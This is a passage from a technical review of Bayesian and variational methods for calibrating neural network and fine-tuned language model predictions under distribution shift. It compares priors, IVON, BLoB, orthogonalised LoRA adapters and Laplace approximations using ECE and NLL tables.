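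Less confident predictions can also discard useful information. A foggy digit is still readable, and the ordinary network classifies it correctly. Even if both kinds of network in the pixelation test had been perfectly calibrated, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other nine classes, the NLL would have been 1.92 at 44% accuracy and 1.30 at 69%. A penalty that moves predictions on foggy images towards equal class probabilities would raise the NLL in a similar way.

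According to Izmailov and colleagues, many approximate methods avoid the problem. In principle, a mean-field Gaussian posterior does not avoid it, because the KL term returns any weight that doesn't affect the likelihood to its prior. In practice, variational networks often start with very narrow weight distributions and a small λ, so such a weight may never return to its prior width. These choices make the network less Bayesian but may protect its accuracy.

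Izmailov and colleagues propose a different prior, which gives low variance to first-layer weights along directions in which the training inputs do not vary. A second prior constrains the sum of the weights, which helps when a corruption raises the average brightness. Both improved accuracy under shift, while the heavy-tailed Laplace and Student-t priors did not solve the problem. The new priors encode the assumption that a feature is irrelevant if it never varied in training.

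### A prior that depends on the test input

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, make the opposite assumption. They consider a logistic regression in which one input variable hardly varies during training. If a test case has a new value of that variable, its coefficient might matter a lot, so they want the prediction to become less certain. Which assumption is right depends on the feature. Fog gives no information about which digit is in an image, but a measurement that was constant across all earlier patients might be important in a new type of patient.

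Their method lets the prior over the weights θ depend on the training inputs and on the test input x*. For a classifier,

ln prior(θ) = Σᵢ Σ_y ln p(y|xᵢ, θ) + Σ_y ln p(y|x*, θ) + constant

where y runs over the K classes. The sum of ln p over the classes equals −K · KL(uniform‖model), up to a constant. So the prior contains a KL penalty towards equal class probabilities at every training input and at the test input. In effect it adds one imaginary outcome of each class at each of these inputs. At full strength this would be far too much, since a flexible ten-class model with one real label at an input would give the correct class a probability of only 2/11, or 0.18. In the experiments, Slavutsky and Blei multiplied the KL term by between 0.001 and 0.01, which makes the imaginary outcomes count for very little.

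A second network takes the test input and a summary of the training set and outputs a Gaussian distribution over the last-layer weights. Each test input therefore has its own approximate posterior, whereas ordinary mean-field inference is limited to a single set of variances for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

Training this second network requires shifted data, which a designer usually lacks. Slavutsky and Blei imitate such data with random subsamples of 20 to 50 training examples, whose make-up differs by chance from that of the whole set. They prove that with enough subsamples, at least one will probably resemble the shifted test data, provided that the test inputs fall in ranges where training data exist. The method is therefore better suited to a changed mix of familiar inputs than to inputs outside the training region. The number of subsamples the proof requires grows exponentially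 as the tolerated mismatch shrinks, while the experiments used 10 to 30.

The paper measures calibration on one synthetic problem, with a single input between 0 and 1 and no training data between 0.3 and 0.7. The method's calibration error was 1.1%, compared with 1.8%, 3.4% and 9.9% for three methods that base uncertainty on distance from the training data. On corrupted photographs, face images and regression datasets, the paper reports accuracy or squared error instead, and the method matched or beat the same competitors. The paper does not compare the method with variational inference under a fixed prior, so the results don't show how much the changing prior contributes.

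### Detecting unfamiliar images with little training data

Bayesian averaging has a clearer advantage when training data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained mean-field networks on up to 5,000 images and averaged 500 sampled networks for each prediction. For the digits they trained from scratch. For CIFAR-10 they started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet and centred the prior on them. They then tested whether various scores separate familiar images from four unfamiliar datasets. The table gives the average AUROC:

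| Score | Digits, 1,000 examples: ordinary | Digits: 500 samples | CIFAR-10, 5,000 examples: ordinary | CIFAR-10: 500 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the prediction | 73.3 | 91.8 | 90.5 | 91.2 |
| Largest logit | 50.4 | 93.5 | 90.7 | 92.6 |
| Disagreement between samples | – | 90.4 | – | 68.7 |

The gain is large for digits, but part of it is probably because the Bayesian network is a better classifier. It classified 95.2% of test digits correctly, compared with 88.3% for the ordinary network. With pre-trained weights, the gain is only one or two points, less than the variation between the four unfamiliar datasets.

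The last row is the mutual information, computed over the sampled networks. It reflects only epistemic uncertainty, so it should be the clearest sign of an unfamiliar input, but on CIFAR-10 it did much worse than entropy. Raina and Schmah attribute this to the Gaussian prior used there; the digit experiments used a mixture of two Gaussians. The two experiments also differ in network, data and pre-training, so comparing them does not test that explanation.

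These scores rank inputs but do not measure ECE or NLL. The study also lacks two baselines that would show where the gain comes from: the variational network with its weights fixed at their means, and an ensemble of ordinary networks.

### Variational training at the scale of language models

The difficulty Ovadia and colleagues had with large networks has since eased. In 2024 Shen and colleagues introduced IVON, an optimiser that trains a mean-field Gaussian posterior with almost the same amount of computation as the standard optimiser Adam. They reported that it matched or beat Adam when training GPT-2 and image networks from scratch.

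Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, applied IVON to fine-tuning. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a language model's original weights and trains a small correction to some of its weight matrices, which is the product of two thin matrices. Only the entries of these thin matrices get a posterior distribution. IVON sets the variance of each as

variance = 1 / (n · (h + δ))

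Here h is the curvature of the average loss in that weight, δ is the strength of weight decay, and n is the effective number of examples in the posterior. In general λ = N/n, where N is the dataset size, so λ = 1 when n = N. With N = 10,000 and h + δ = 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.1 at λ = 1 and 0.01 at λ = 0.01. A weight with no curvature, such as one attached to a constant pixel, keeps the full prior variance, 1/(nδ).

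After training, Cong and colleagues set the 10% of weights with the highest variance in each adapter matrix to zero. This improved calibration, and accuracy stayed the same or rose. The step resembles the remedy of Izmailov and colleagues because it removes weights that the data barely constrain, so their prior spread doesn't affect the prediction.

Some fine-tuning studies report results for a single network at the mean weights as well as for an average of ten sampled networks. The comparison separates what training contributes from what averaging contributes. The table includes BLoB, an earlier variational method for LoRA, and figures for it on another model from Xiang, Li and Lu (2026), in *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters*. Each entry is an average over several question-answering datasets, with test questions from the same datasets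 as the training questions:

| Model and method | Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Variational, mean weights | Variational, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, IVON | ECE, % | 18.7 | 13.3 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, IVON | NLL | 1.74 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, BLoB | ECE, % | 18.7 | 10.9 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, BLoB | NLL | 1.74 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, BLoB | ECE, % | 21.1 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
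| Llama-2-7B, BLoB | NLL | 1.98 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

Most of the improvement in NLL came from training, before any averaging. For ECE, training and averaging contributed more equally, and averaging contributed more than training for Llama-2-7B. Averaging can lower accuracy slightly. With BLoB on Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy fell from 80.1% at the mean weights to 78.4%, while with IVON it fell by only 0.1 points.

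The gain at the mean weights may not come from the KL term alone. Variational training computes the loss at randomly perturbed weights, which adds roughly half the sum of variance times curvature to the loss and so discourages solutions whose loss rises steeply when the weights change slightly. The IVON figures also include the effect of removing high-variance weights.

### Fine-tuned language models on other question sets

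Xiang and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B under distribution shift after fine-tuning it on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. ARC-Easy, another set of school science questions, is a mild shift, and the college chemistry and physics questions from the MMLU exam are a larger one.

Xiang and colleagues put a distribution only on the last layer's weights, with a full covariance matrix for each answer class. The variance of a logit is φᵀSφ, where φ is the language model's feature vector for the question and S is the covariance. In feature directions without training data, the weights keep their prior variance, so the prediction widens. This fails if the model maps unfamiliar questions to the same features as familiar ones. LoRA makes this more likely, because its correction tends to act along little more than one direction, even when its matrices allow more. Xiang and colleagues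 therefore use an orthogonalised adapter, which forces the columns of its outer matrices to be perpendicular. This raised the effective number of directions from about 1.5 to 2.9.

The variational last layer uses the standard ELBO weight, λ = 1. Several rows of the table use a Laplace approximation, which adds uncertainty after ordinary training by fitting a Gaussian around the trained weights. The Gaussian's width depends on the curvature of the loss and on the prior.

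| Training | ARC-Easy ECE, % | Chemistry ECE, % | Physics ECE, % | ARC-Easy NLL | Chemistry NLL | Physics NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, ordinary | 10.3 | 28.7 | 37.0 | 0.63 | 1.75 | 1.94 |
| LoRA, Laplace afterwards | 5.1 | 11.7 | 13.0 | 0.39 | 1.19 | 1.22 |
| LoRA, BLoB | 5.1 | 13.2 | 11.3 | 0.41 | 1.18 | 1.31 |
| Orthogonalised, ordinary | 8.4 | 26.3 | 33.2 | 0.50 | 1.56 | 1.61 |
| Orthogonalised, Laplace on last layer | 7.3 | 14.9 | 13.8 | 0.48 | 1.42 | 1.46 |
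| Orthogonalised, variational last layer | 4.1 | 15.1 | 15.6 | 0.44 | 1.21 | 1.27 |
| The same, then Laplace | 3.9 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.20 |

On the college questions, ordinary fine-tuning did worse than a uniform forecast over the four answers (NLL 1.39), and the variational methods did slightly better than that forecast. Their improvement over ordinary fine-tuning is far larger than the one Ortega and colleagues found when they applied function-space inference to a shifted sentiment task.

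The small ECE differences between the Bayesian methods on the college questions mean little. MMLU's college chemistry and physics tests have only about 100 questions each. With ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 10% on such a test by chance, so an ECE of 10.3% is about as low as the test can measure. NLL does not depend on bins and is the better metric here.

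Fitting a Laplace approximation after ordinary LoRA training can improve calibration without a KL term in the loss. It cut the ECE by more than half and left accuracy at 48.0% on chemistry and 43.3% on physics, because the central weights did not change. The prior still matters, since it limits how wide the Gaussian can be.

The orthogonalised adapters allow a closer comparison, because the Laplace and variational versions both place a Gaussian on the last layer alone. On the college questions, adding Laplace to ordinary training produced nearly all of the reduction in ECE. Variational training did not reduce ECE further, but it lowered the NLL by another 0.2. The claim by Xiang and colleagues that variational training is the main source of good calibration therefore holds less well here than on ARC-Easy. The extra 0.2 is not due to the KL term alone, because the variational objective also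 trains the adapter, which changes the features.

A KL penalty can also help a single network without any averaging. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, observed that calibration is best early in training and then worsens while accuracy rises only slightly. They use validation data to choose a saved copy of the model from that early stage, then train with an added penalty, λ · KL(early model‖current model), at the training inputs. A second KL term pulls each prediction towards probabilities based on how close the example's early features are to the average features of each class. They recommend a weight between 0.1 and 0.3 for each term.

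The early model acts as an output prior that varies by example. Suppose the early model and the feature-based target each have weight 0.2, and the label has weight 1. If the early model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and the feature-based target gave it 0.5, the best prediction is (1 + 0.12 + 0.10)/1.4 = 0.87. If they gave it 0.95 and 0.9, the best prediction is 0.98. Label smoothing would reduce confidence equally on both examples.

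Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy and tested it on ARC-Challenge, which has harder questions of the same kind, on the science set SciQ and on the common-sense set CSQA:

| Training | ARC-Challenge ECE, % | SciQ ECE, % | CSQA ECE, % | CSQA accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.3 | 6.7 | 25.4 | 72.1 |
| Label smoothing | 18.7 | 5.0 | 21.8 | 72.2 |
| Evidential deep learning | 13.3 | 2.3 | 18.4 | 72.5 |
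| Penalty towards the early model | 9.3 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 73.1 |

The penalty halved the ECE on two of the three sets but lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge by about two points. The same method had an ECE of 1.7% on ARC-Easy itself, so calibration still worsened with the shift. The ranking on SciQ depends on the binning. With bins that hold equal numbers of questions, the calibration error was 5.5% for evidential deep learning and 3.1% for the new penalty. Xie and colleagues do not report NLL.

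This method is not variational. Like label smoothing, it acts only at training inputs, so any benefit on unfamiliar questions comes through the shared weights. Xie and colleagues tested each KL term separately only on familiar data. For a model trained and tested on ARC-Challenge, the early-model penalty alone lowered the ECE from 17.2% to 7.5%, and the two terms together lowered it to 3.6%.

None of these studies separates the effect of the KL term from that of averaging predictions over sampled networks by testing all four combinations on shifted data. Removing the KL term from variational training would not isolate its effect either, because the term keeps the weight variances from shrinking. Without it, the sampled networks would become nearly identical, and averaging them would change little. A better test would fix the variances at their trained values, remove the KL term's pull on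 the means, and score the mean weights and the sampled average separately on shifted questions.
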